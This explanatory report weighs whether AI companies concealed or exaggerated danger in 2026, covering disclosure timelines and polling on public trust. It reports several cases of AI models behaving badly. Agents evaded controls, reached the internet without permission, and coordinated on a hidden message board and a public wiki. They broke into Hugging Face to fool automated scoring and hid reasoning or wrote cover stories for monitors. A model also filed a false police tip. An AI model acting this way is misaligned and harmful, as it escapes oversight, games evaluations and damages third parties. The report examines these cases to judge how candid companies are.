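He also said that serious industry leaders were "on record" about the possibility of human extinction, so he was not accusing them of hiding that belief. When he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, he was asking readers to take the warnings seriously.

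Coxon did not allege concealment, but the headlines made this easy to miss. Axios called him a whistleblower, which suggests he had exposed hidden wrongdoing. Fortune's headline on the Associated Press story said he was alarmed by what he had seen in three years at "the lab", but the three years were his combined time at the two companies, and he had spent only four months at Anthropic. A researcher that new might not have learned of any concealment, so his silence about it is limited evidence that there was none.

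Speaking out cost him money, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, although he still has equity in OpenAI. Two colleagues still at Anthropic backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that developers continue because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

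Neither company responded at first. Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei and Altman were calling for AI development to slow down, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Their calls addressed Coxon's demand for caution more than his charge of irresponsibility, because both companies were still competing to build stronger models. OpenAI had told reporters that on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

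### The staff who spoke to Axios

On 24 November Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources who knew about the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. They said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

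Some staff thought the problems had a technical solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One option under discussion was to keep the most advanced models for internal use. Employees also told Axios that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

These are accusations of bad judgment, and partly predictions of it. The descriptions of the tests come closest to an accusation of concealment. Leaders had already warned the public in general terms. Hubinger wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for Anthropic to keep safe. But the public cannot learn from a general warning that a particular model misled its monitors, or how often. Whether the companies are hiding such results depends on what they have found, whom they have told and how long they have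 waited, and the public cannot work out any of this from anonymous descriptions.

Neither company's reply disputed the account. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The point about internal models is sensible, since a model that staff cannot control may do harm inside the company too, but the spokesperson did not say how the unreleased models behaved.

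Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but few compared with the thousands of people who work at the two companies. Some may also have heard about the same tests from the same colleagues, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. The claim that the unreleased models are very capable is easier to believe, because an unreleased version of Claude helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Anyone with the expertise can check that proof, but there is no comparable evidence for the claim that the models are hard to control.

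### The charge that companies exaggerate the danger

Other critics think the companies are making AI sound more dangerous than it is. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*). In October 2025 he had accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by using fear to obtain rules that would favour it over smaller companies. Trump called talk of risks to humanity a hoax designed to help China.

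Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an outrageous lie. Uljan Sharka, who runs the Italian AI company Domyn, has also accused the big labs of exaggerating danger for their own advantage.

These critics have their own interests. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, Sharka runs a smaller competitor, and Sacks advises a president who opposes new AI rules. But the companies do benefit from alarm. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks their calls for caution are meant to win over investors before the companies sell shares to the public. If investors and suppliers see the biggest companies as the safest choice, smaller competitors will struggle to grow. He called this a "moat", with safety as the stated reason for it (Hürriyet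 Daily News, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled*).

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction puts the companies in a more comfortable position because it draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in weapons. Her criticism could hold even if the warnings are true and the companies sincerely believe them.

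Amodei answered the regulatory capture charge in October 2025 by noting that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. That is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted this law to burden start-ups, but it doesn't address Rolfes's argument, in which the competitive advantage comes from the confidence of investors and suppliers and requires no law. Anthropic also told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, since before it had a share sale to promote. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had recently paused the training of its most advanced models.

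Some of the companies' behaviour fits poorly with the theory that public fear is good for business. A week before Coxon resigned, Altman complained that the industry had done a "terrible job" of explaining AI's benefits to the public (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*). He would have had little reason to say so if fear helped business. OpenAI also decided to delay its share sale, according to NPR, though its timetable had already slipped. Anthropic, however, went ahead with its own sale in the autumn after Amodei's warnings, so the warnings cannot have frightened investors very much.

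### What would separate the two charges

If a company is hiding danger or exaggerating it, its private evidence doesn't match its public statements. Whether the evidence is more alarming or less alarming than the statements shows which charge is right.

| Evidence | If the company hides danger | If the company exaggerates danger |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test results | Worse than the published results | Milder than the public warnings |
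| Private views of staff | More worried than the leaders sound | Less worried than the leaders sound |
| Findings of outside testers | More serious than the company's own | Less serious than the company's own |
| Later incidents | Serious ones the company knew about and did not report | Fewer or milder than it said it expected |

The evidence about private views mostly counts against deliberate exaggeration. Marks says concern rises with seniority, and the staff who spoke to Axios were more worried than they thought their executives were. Fortune (2026) notes that people more senior than Coxon had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to slow development deliberately. It seems unlikely that so many people would take part in a sales campaign, especially that some would give up money for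 it.

They could all be sincere and wrong. People who join a company because they think AI is dangerous may encourage each other's fears, and building something powerful may lead them to overestimate it. One check is to ask experts outside these companies. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate is therefore close to what many researchers already believed, although his covers only a decade and no survey can show that any of these numbers is right.

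There is also evidence that some of the danger is real. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no reason to help OpenAI advertise. An intrusion is far less serious than extinction, so a sceptic can accept that it happened and still reject the larger warnings.

A company that keeps building stronger models could be hiding the danger from others, or it could disbelieve its own warnings. It could also believe them and think, as Marks says developers do, that a less careful competitor would otherwise build such models first. Continuing to build therefore does not show which accusation is right. Stopping would be more informative, since a company that exaggerates the danger has no reason to give up revenue. But when OpenAI says it has paused training, outsiders need to know which models it paused, for how long and what it trained in the meantime.

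Legal documents are better evidence of whether a company hides risks than of whether it exaggerates them. As Nolan notes, both companies must describe their risks in the prospectus that the US securities regulator requires before a share sale. Investors can sue if a prospectus leaves out an important risk, but they rarely have grounds to sue if it overstates one. Lawyers therefore tend to include every danger they can think of.

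The same company could also do both, overstating a future catastrophe while saying too little about a safeguard that failed last month. Shoker suspects something close to this. A warning about AI in general does a company little harm, because it applies equally to competitors and makes the technology sound powerful. So Altman's and Amodei's warnings about superintelligence are weak evidence that either would be candid about a fault in a particular model.

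Testing that would require comparing what staff wrote about a model before its release with what the company told its board and the public at the time. The Musk trial made a little of this comparison possible for OpenAI's conduct in 2023, after Musk, a wealthy litigant, had forced former insiders to answer questions under oath.

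## What companies disclosed about the incidents of 2026, and when

This kind of comparison is possible for the incidents of 2026 without a lawsuit, because several companies later published accounts of what their models had done and what their staff had noticed. The most fully documented incident is the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI, Hugging Face and Reuters have each described it, and their accounts agree on most of the dates.

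### From the first messages to the break-in

OpenAI gave its main account on 26 August in a technical report about AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on an internal server asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and left their own, turning the server into an improvised message board.

On 26 May, agents reached the internet in ways OpenAI had not permitted. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and some of this unauthorised access. The team had therefore seen early versions of both problems more than six weeks before the break-in.

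On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents' traffic then overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server, so they took it offline, repaired it and reported a flaw in its software to the developer. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time and did not see how much the agents' communication mattered. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents were on the internet again.

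Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but OpenAI did not notice it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that the company had told law enforcement. The company did not yet know which model was responsible. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the attack's sophistication had made the company suspect a frontier lab, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

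OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a blog post by Willison (2026), dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI staff. On 19 July an alert about activity inside OpenAI's systems led to an investigation. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, and from this OpenAI learned that its own agents were probably the intruders. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

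### What OpenAI left out at first

OpenAI (2026) made its announcement quickly and called its findings preliminary, but left out the message board, the alert of 27 June and the server crash. It described the test environment as "highly isolated", although responders had found an administrator-level compromise there on 5 July.

OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This sentence followed a description of the attack on Hugging Face, so a reader would probably conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack itself. Its investigation actually began three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, with an alert about separate activity on OpenAI's own systems. The sentence is defensible if "this anomalous activity" means everything the agents did, but it gave OpenAI too much credit.

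Within days, reporters supplied some of the missing details. *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) cited sources who said that the company had taken at least a week to realise what had happened. They also described earlier warning signs, including notes in which an agent had left instructions for escaping OpenAI's controls. A spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked what they were. One may be the date of the first contact with Hugging Face, which Reuters put at around 20 July. OpenAI's August report nevertheless confirmed the main point. The first warning signs it lists date from May, much earlier than those Reuters could date.

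On 28 July an executive at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed that the agents had also hacked one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). In an update the same day, OpenAI said its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services it did not name. The update was seven bullet points long, while Hugging Face's account of the attack ran to 23 pages, as Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

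OpenAI staff publicly described the message board on 5 August at the Black Hat security conference. The responders' 27 June decision appeared in the technical report three weeks later. That report still left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI's first announcement said the models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, later concluded that the agents could already produce answers and had broken in to find out how the automated scoring worked so they could fool it. This error does not count against OpenAI's candour, because a company that publishes within a day will make such mistakes. The same excuse does not apply to the earlier alerts, which OpenAI's own responders had handled only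 weeks before.

### Concealment, inattention or misjudgment

OpenAI may have hidden what it knew, failed to notice what its agents were doing, or noticed their behavior without understanding what it meant. Each explanation fits some parts of the record better than others.

The evidence about the break-in itself is consistent with OpenAI having failed to notice it. OpenAI has acknowledged that the software it uses to monitor models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. The company's behaviour also suggests that it did not know on 17 July that its agents were responsible. That day it asked the victim, Hugging Face, whether OpenAI's data was safe, which would have been a reckless bluff if it had known. Three days later it brought Hugging Face the credentials that exposed its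 role. Delangue wrote that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Staff did notice the incidents in May and June, so misjudgment is a more plausible explanation for those months than ignorance. An OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and people who often see agents misbehave may stop treating it as an emergency. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that its tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

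This explanation also suits OpenAI best, since people forgive poor judgment more easily than dishonesty. The claim that its leaders did not know about the message board rests on OpenAI's word. METR and Redwood had access to agents' transcripts, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the decision of 27 June, the leaders' response to the server crash and the writing of the 21 July announcement. Not For Private Gain points out that it is also unclear whether anyone told the board's Safety and Security Committee about the earlier failures.

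Concealment is a poor explanation for what OpenAI did before 20 July. It is a better explanation for the incomplete announcement, but OpenAI volunteered much of the missing information within five weeks. By then, Congress and the press were asking questions, and the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general had told the company on 3 August to preserve its records. That pressure makes the full account weaker evidence of candour.

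### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had also been using a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers as a message board. This less famous incident is a better test of disclosure, because no large company was in a position to complain. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives the dates, which come from an investigation led by independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective.

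The agents first posted on 24 May and eventually made about 17,000 posts, many of them about how to do better on tests. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting pages, and agents put up backups. On 21 June someone browsed the wiki from OpenAI's network in San Francisco, and the editing stopped the next day. The researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had found the agents and shut them down.

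OpenAI said nothing publicly until 5 September, the day after the researchers published their findings. If staff found the wiki on 21 June, the company had known for 11 weeks by then. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has not said when it learned of the activity. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. As Nolan reports it, this denial does not address the allegation about executives.

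OpenAI said it had treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, as a research question to cover in publications such as system cards. The Hugging Face break-in went through a different process because it was a security incident. The company considered the wiki posts similar to behaviour it had already described in its research.

The explanation is believable, because large organisations do sort problems this way. But describing a type of behaviour in a research document doesn't tell a wiki moderator whose agents are filling his site. In September OpenAI was still notifying people its models had affected less seriously.

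The wiki also makes the responders' decision of 27 June harder to excuse. Less than a week earlier, other OpenAI staff had apparently shut down agents that were coordinating on a public website. Either nobody told the responders, or they knew and still thought a message board inside the company was harmless.

In its update of 28 July, OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face break-in. That may be true even counting the wiki incident, since anybody could edit the wiki and the agents didn't have to break in. But the wording let OpenAI leave out an incident that at least some of its staff apparently knew about. Representative Pat Ryan says he and a colleague wrote to OpenAI after the break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer.

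The wiki is therefore the stronger case for concealment. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not disclose the activity, and at least two members of Congress say they had asked. It is unclear whether the people who decided not to disclose it saw it as a risk or as one more odd research result. The employees' claim of pressure suggests that those people saw a risk, but the claim comes from anonymous sources, and no document supporting it is public.

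### What Anthropic and Meta found when they looked

OpenAI's announcement led other companies to check their own tests. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Not For Private Gain, staff in both cases had accidentally run the models without isolating them from the internet. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious of the three.

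Zvi writes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing, and that three of those cases involved hacking real websites. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests. Anthropic deserves credit for looking for bad news and publishing what it found, but it had the evidence all along and had not examined it. Zvi asks why anyone should be sure the company would notice next time.

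On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed incidents that it had missed, or at least found late. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

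In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported in October. Anthropic's review started the same month as the tip, so either the tip came too late for the review or the review did not catch it.

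The complaint combines slow detection, which suggests weak monitoring, with slow reporting after detection, which would raise a question about candour. The police had reason to object to both, since a false lead in a murder case can waste an investigator's time whatever the cause.

### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic made a more serious admission in its August risk report, which said that for eleven months its bioweapon filters had not covered any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of these vendors could not have stopped even the less capable of the attackers Anthropic plans for.

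A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review. Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which testers tried to get harmful answers, leaving 62 others.

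Those results are fairly reassuring, but the check depended on one model's judgment. Anthropic also concedes that before April an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

The filters were running again in April, but Anthropic did not disclose the gap until 14 August. If it noticed the problem when it fixed it, it took about four months to tell the public. Anthropic could easily have defended staying silent while the gap was open, because an announcement would have told attackers where they could get a job to exploit it. That reason was much weaker once the filters were running again. The company may have needed time to search the transcripts, or it may have waited for its next scheduled risk report.

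Even so, the disclosure is some of the best evidence of candour from any company in 2026. It is stronger evidence than an admission that follows a victim's complaint, because nobody forced the company to make it. No outsider had found the gap or was likely to, since the logging had been off and a contractor who got a dangerous answer would not have known that a filter should have blocked it.

### Google's training error

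Google disclosed a training error that involved neither an outside victim nor a failed safeguard for the public. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), the company described a training run in which it had accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

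Google's disclosure is useful to other developers, many of whom monitor models by reading their reasoning. A training error that teaches a model not to mention its shortcuts makes that monitoring less reliable. Google deserves credit for publishing the numbers, though the admission did it little harm, because it presented the error as an example of why its normal policy is not to penalise a model's reasoning.

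Anthropic had made a similar admission two months earlier. Its August report included a section on exposing models' reasoning to grading pressure, which, in Zvi's summary, had happened "quite a lot".

### Comparing the delays

| Case | When it happened | When the company noticed | When it became public | Who found it | Legal duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July 2026, after warning signs from May | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face | None in the US; EU rules cover security breaches |
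| OpenAI: German wiki | 24 May–22 June 2026 | Apparently by 21 June | 4 September (researchers), 5 September (OpenAI) | A moderator, then outside researchers | None in the US; unclear in the EU |
| Anthropic: hacked websites during tests | By July 2026 | Late July | Late July | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement | Probably none in the US |
| Meta: unauthorised access during tests | By July 2026 | By late July | Late July | Unclear | Probably none in the US |
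| Anthropic: missing filters | May 2025–April 2026 | Probably by April 2026 | 14 August 2026 | Anthropic | Probably none |
| Anthropic: false police tip | July 2026 | Within about two months | 9 October 2026 | Anthropic | Probably none |
| Google: training error | Before October 2026 | Before October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | Google | Probably none |

Legal reporting requirements explain little about when companies disclosed these incidents. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover events like the wiki incident. The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe.

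It is unclear whether every incident here had to be reported. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category neatly, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Reporting an incident to the authorities also may not inform the public. The European Commission did not confirm that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki until the story was public, and it would not say when the report had arrived.

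How long OpenAI took to disclose depends on the starting point. It published one day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident, which is fast, but 24 days after the responders' decision of 27 June and eight weeks after the unauthorised internet access of 26 May. If the delay is counted from when a company notices a problem, a company that monitors its models badly can have an excellent record, because the time it took to notice is left out. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the voluntary policy it published on 16 September, has this weakness, since the deadlines depend on decisions by OpenAI's own staff.

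Counting from the event itself avoids this, but it can make a company look worse for being honest. By that measure the missing filters are the worst case in the table, because 15 months passed between the start of the problem and its disclosure. But the case would probably not be in the table if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

### Why a company that reports more can look worse

The number of incidents a company publishes depends on how many it has, how many it notices and how many of those it reports. Suppose one company has 10 incidents in a year, notices 8 and reports them all. Another has 30, notices 10 and reports 2. The public sees 8 incidents at the first company and 2 at the second, although the second had three times as many incidents as the first.

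A company may have disclosed few incidents because its safeguards are good, because it monitors poorly, or because it didn't report what it found. Google and Meta have fewer entries here than Anthropic, but this doesn't show that their models misbehave less. Anthropic has more entries partly because it reviewed its old tests and publishes regular risk reports.

How people react to a disclosure also depends on what they expected. Zvi thought better of Anthropic after its August report partly because he had already expected mistakes at least as bad. Someone who had assumed the filters were working would have learned only that they weren't. The second reaction is probably more common, since few people try to estimate how many mistakes a company has yet to discover. The Next Web's headline was about 133 million chats with the filters off, and a headline about how promptly a company disclosed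 a mistake seems unlikely.

Detailed disclosures also give critics better evidence. Not For Private Gain argues that the Hugging Face break-in was foreseeable and avoidable. Its best evidence is the advice of 27 June that stopping the test was not required, which the group could quote only because OpenAI had published it. The criticism is fair, but another company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a shorter report with fewer dates would have been safer to publish.

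Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to go further and release redacted records of what the agents had done, according to Fortune (2026). Such records would make a company's account easier to check, but they would also expose every warning sign its staff had missed. A company that releases them will look worse than competitors that refuse, unless they all have to publish the same things.

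## What the public, employees and investors believe

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 74% of adults had little or no trust in those leaders, including 45% who had none. Another 24% had some or a lot of trust, including 3% who had a lot. The poll covered 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

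In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% opposed it. Because only 14% did not support the requirement, at least two in five of the people who trust the leaders must have supported it.

### How the wording changes the answer

Other polls word the question differently and get very different results. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,048 US adults on 6 May for *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026). Only 12% agreed that the leaders of US AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy, and 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about their products' limitations and risks. But only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run these companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement about the leaders.

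All but 2% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll chose a level of trust. Those without a firm view may have picked "not so much" because they had no reason to express more trust. In March and April, 73% of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic and 44% had none of OpenAI. Laughlin concludes that "these are not hardened opinions".

People also seem to view the brands more favorably than the executives. Across the leading AI brands in the Morning Consult data, an average of 25% of adults trusted the brand, 17% distrusted it and 58% had no opinion. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) reported in August that people in Europe and the US trusted the makers of AI even less than the technology.

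Young adults are especially distrustful of individual technology executives. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an August survey for CNBC that asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine technology executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Of those surveyed, 69% distrusted Altman, about the same as Elon Musk (70%) and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta (71%). Alex Karp, who runs the data analysis company Palantir, did worst, with 81% distrusting him. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, but only 35% trusted him.

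*Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of US adults were worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Respondents could have this worry and still believe what the companies publish, since a company can be honest about weak safeguards.

Britons are no fonder of the companies. About three in five have a negative view of them, as Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported on 2 October. But tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

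A company can be well regarded even when its industry is unpopular. In May, Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands in the US, according to Axios (2026).

### Fear of AI is a different attitude

Many polls that seem to measure distrust of AI companies measure fear of what they are building. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of US adults held that view in an October AP-NORC poll, while 27% thought the pace was about right. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it.

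People can fear AI because they trust the companies. Those who believe the warnings from Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have good reason to worry, while those who think the warnings are marketing may distrust both men without being worried about AI. A rise in fear after the leaders' September warnings could therefore mean that people believed them.

### Whether the accusations caused the distrust

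The best way to test whether an accusation changes trust in AI leaders would be for a pollster to ask the same question about that trust before and after it. Quinnipiac's March release, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports no such question. The closest was whether the people or organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. Only 5% said they do, 47% said they do not, and 46% chose the option of saying they did not know enough.

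That 47% is not directly comparable with September's 74%, so the difference does not show the effect of the summer's scandals. The questions were different, and the large group who said in March that they did not know enough had to choose another answer in September.

Pollsters have asked some questions about AI itself more than once. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is especially useful because 1,241 people answered in both rounds.

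| Question to US adults | Earlier answer | Later answer | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | Musk trial, break-in at Hugging Face, German wiki, Coxon's resignation |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | German wiki, Coxon's resignation |
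| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg) | 42%, February–March 2026 | 39%, June–July 2026 | Musk trial |
| I oppose a data centre in my area (Quinnipiac) | 65%, March 2026 | 72%, September 2026 | Same as in the first row |
| I oppose new data centres in my area (Annenberg) | 49%, February–March 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 | Musk trial |

A difference of less than about five points between two Quinnipiac polls of this size could plausibly be chance. By that standard, expectations of harm stayed the same through six months of accusations and incidents, while opposition to data centres grew. Negative views rose three points in the Reuters/Ipsos poll to their highest level since the question was first asked in March, but that rise could also be chance if each month's sample was around 1,000 people.

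The Annenberg survey interviewed people before and after former colleagues of Altman testified at trial about his honesty. Among those who answered both times, the share expecting AI to harm the country fell by 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3, so pessimism probably did not rise much over that period. Interviewing ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI told the public that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the results don't reflect any reaction to that news.

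None of these comparisons uses a question about whether the companies are honest. A person can stop believing anything Altman says and still expect AI to be useful at work. Even if pollsters had asked an ideal question before and after the events of September, they would have struggled to separate the effects of the wiki disclosure, Coxon's resignation and the leaders' calls for a slowdown, which all came within about a week.

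A survey experiment could separate these effects. Pollsters would randomly assign respondents to three groups, telling the first nothing, the second about an accusation of concealment, and the third about the same accusation and a clean outside audit. Each group would need about 1,100 people, nearly as many as Quinnipiac interviewed in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in distrust from 74% to 79%. None of the polls here varied what people learned about disclosures, whistleblowers or audits, so they don't show how much an accusation lowers trust in an AI company. The laboratory studies of accused job applicants suggest that an accusation would lower trust, but they don't measure the size of the effect for AI companies.

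Trust in individual brands is only suggestive evidence of how accusations of concealment affect public opinion. Morning Consult tracks net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. The average for ten leading AI brands rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to 12.1 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. If accusations of concealment had caused most of the fall, OpenAI's net trust should have dropped sharply, since the company faced the best-documented ones. It fell by only 2.2 points in the year to April, compared with 5.0 for Meta AI and 5.5 for xAI, while Google's Gemini gained six points. These figures predate most of 2026's revelations, so little can be inferred from them about what happened afterwards.

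### Other reasons to distrust the companies

Worry about jobs is a strong alternative to safety scandals as an explanation for public distrust of AI companies. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, according to Quinnipiac. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% over the same period, before most of the year's safety scandals. People who think a company's product will take work from them or their children have reason to be wary of its chief executive even without a whistleblower's allegations, though some third factor could have caused both increases.

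Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years. The change was especially large among young adults, who had become more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs and its overall impact.

In March, 72% of the people who opposed a data centre in their area cited electricity costs as a reason, and 64% cited water use. Concern about electricity bills may explain why opposition to data centres kept growing when expectations of harm in daily life did not, since families see their bills every month but cannot observe a misaligned model.

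Some of the distrust has little to do with AI. Morning Consult asked whether people trust various institutions to use AI responsibly and subtracted the share who said no from the share who said yes. AI companies scored −14, slightly better than large technology companies (−18), news organisations (−22) and the federal government (−28). Likewise, in the CNBC survey, Zuckerberg was about as unpopular as Altman, even though Altman's former colleagues had testified under oath about false statements on safety reviews.

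Opinion of OpenAI has also become more partisan. Its reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in May 2026. Axios links the shift to both the change of administration and the progress of AI. Voters of both parties could read the accusations against Altman, so the accusations alone cannot easily explain a gap that size.

In Britain, 65% of the public think AI's economic benefits will go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, according to King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*. When YouGov had an AI interview Americans at length about the technology, 32% brought up AI companies' responsibilities, with complaints about profit motives and a lack of transparency.

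A perceived lack of candour is still one reason for distrust. A third of Americans told Morning Consult that AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk, slightly fewer than the 38% who said the companies' products threaten jobs. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) had already found that 73% thought businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI, and the figure was 76% in March 2026. Those questions covered every business that uses AI, though, so the answers could reflect concern about a bank not mentioning its chatbot as well as a developer hiding a test result.

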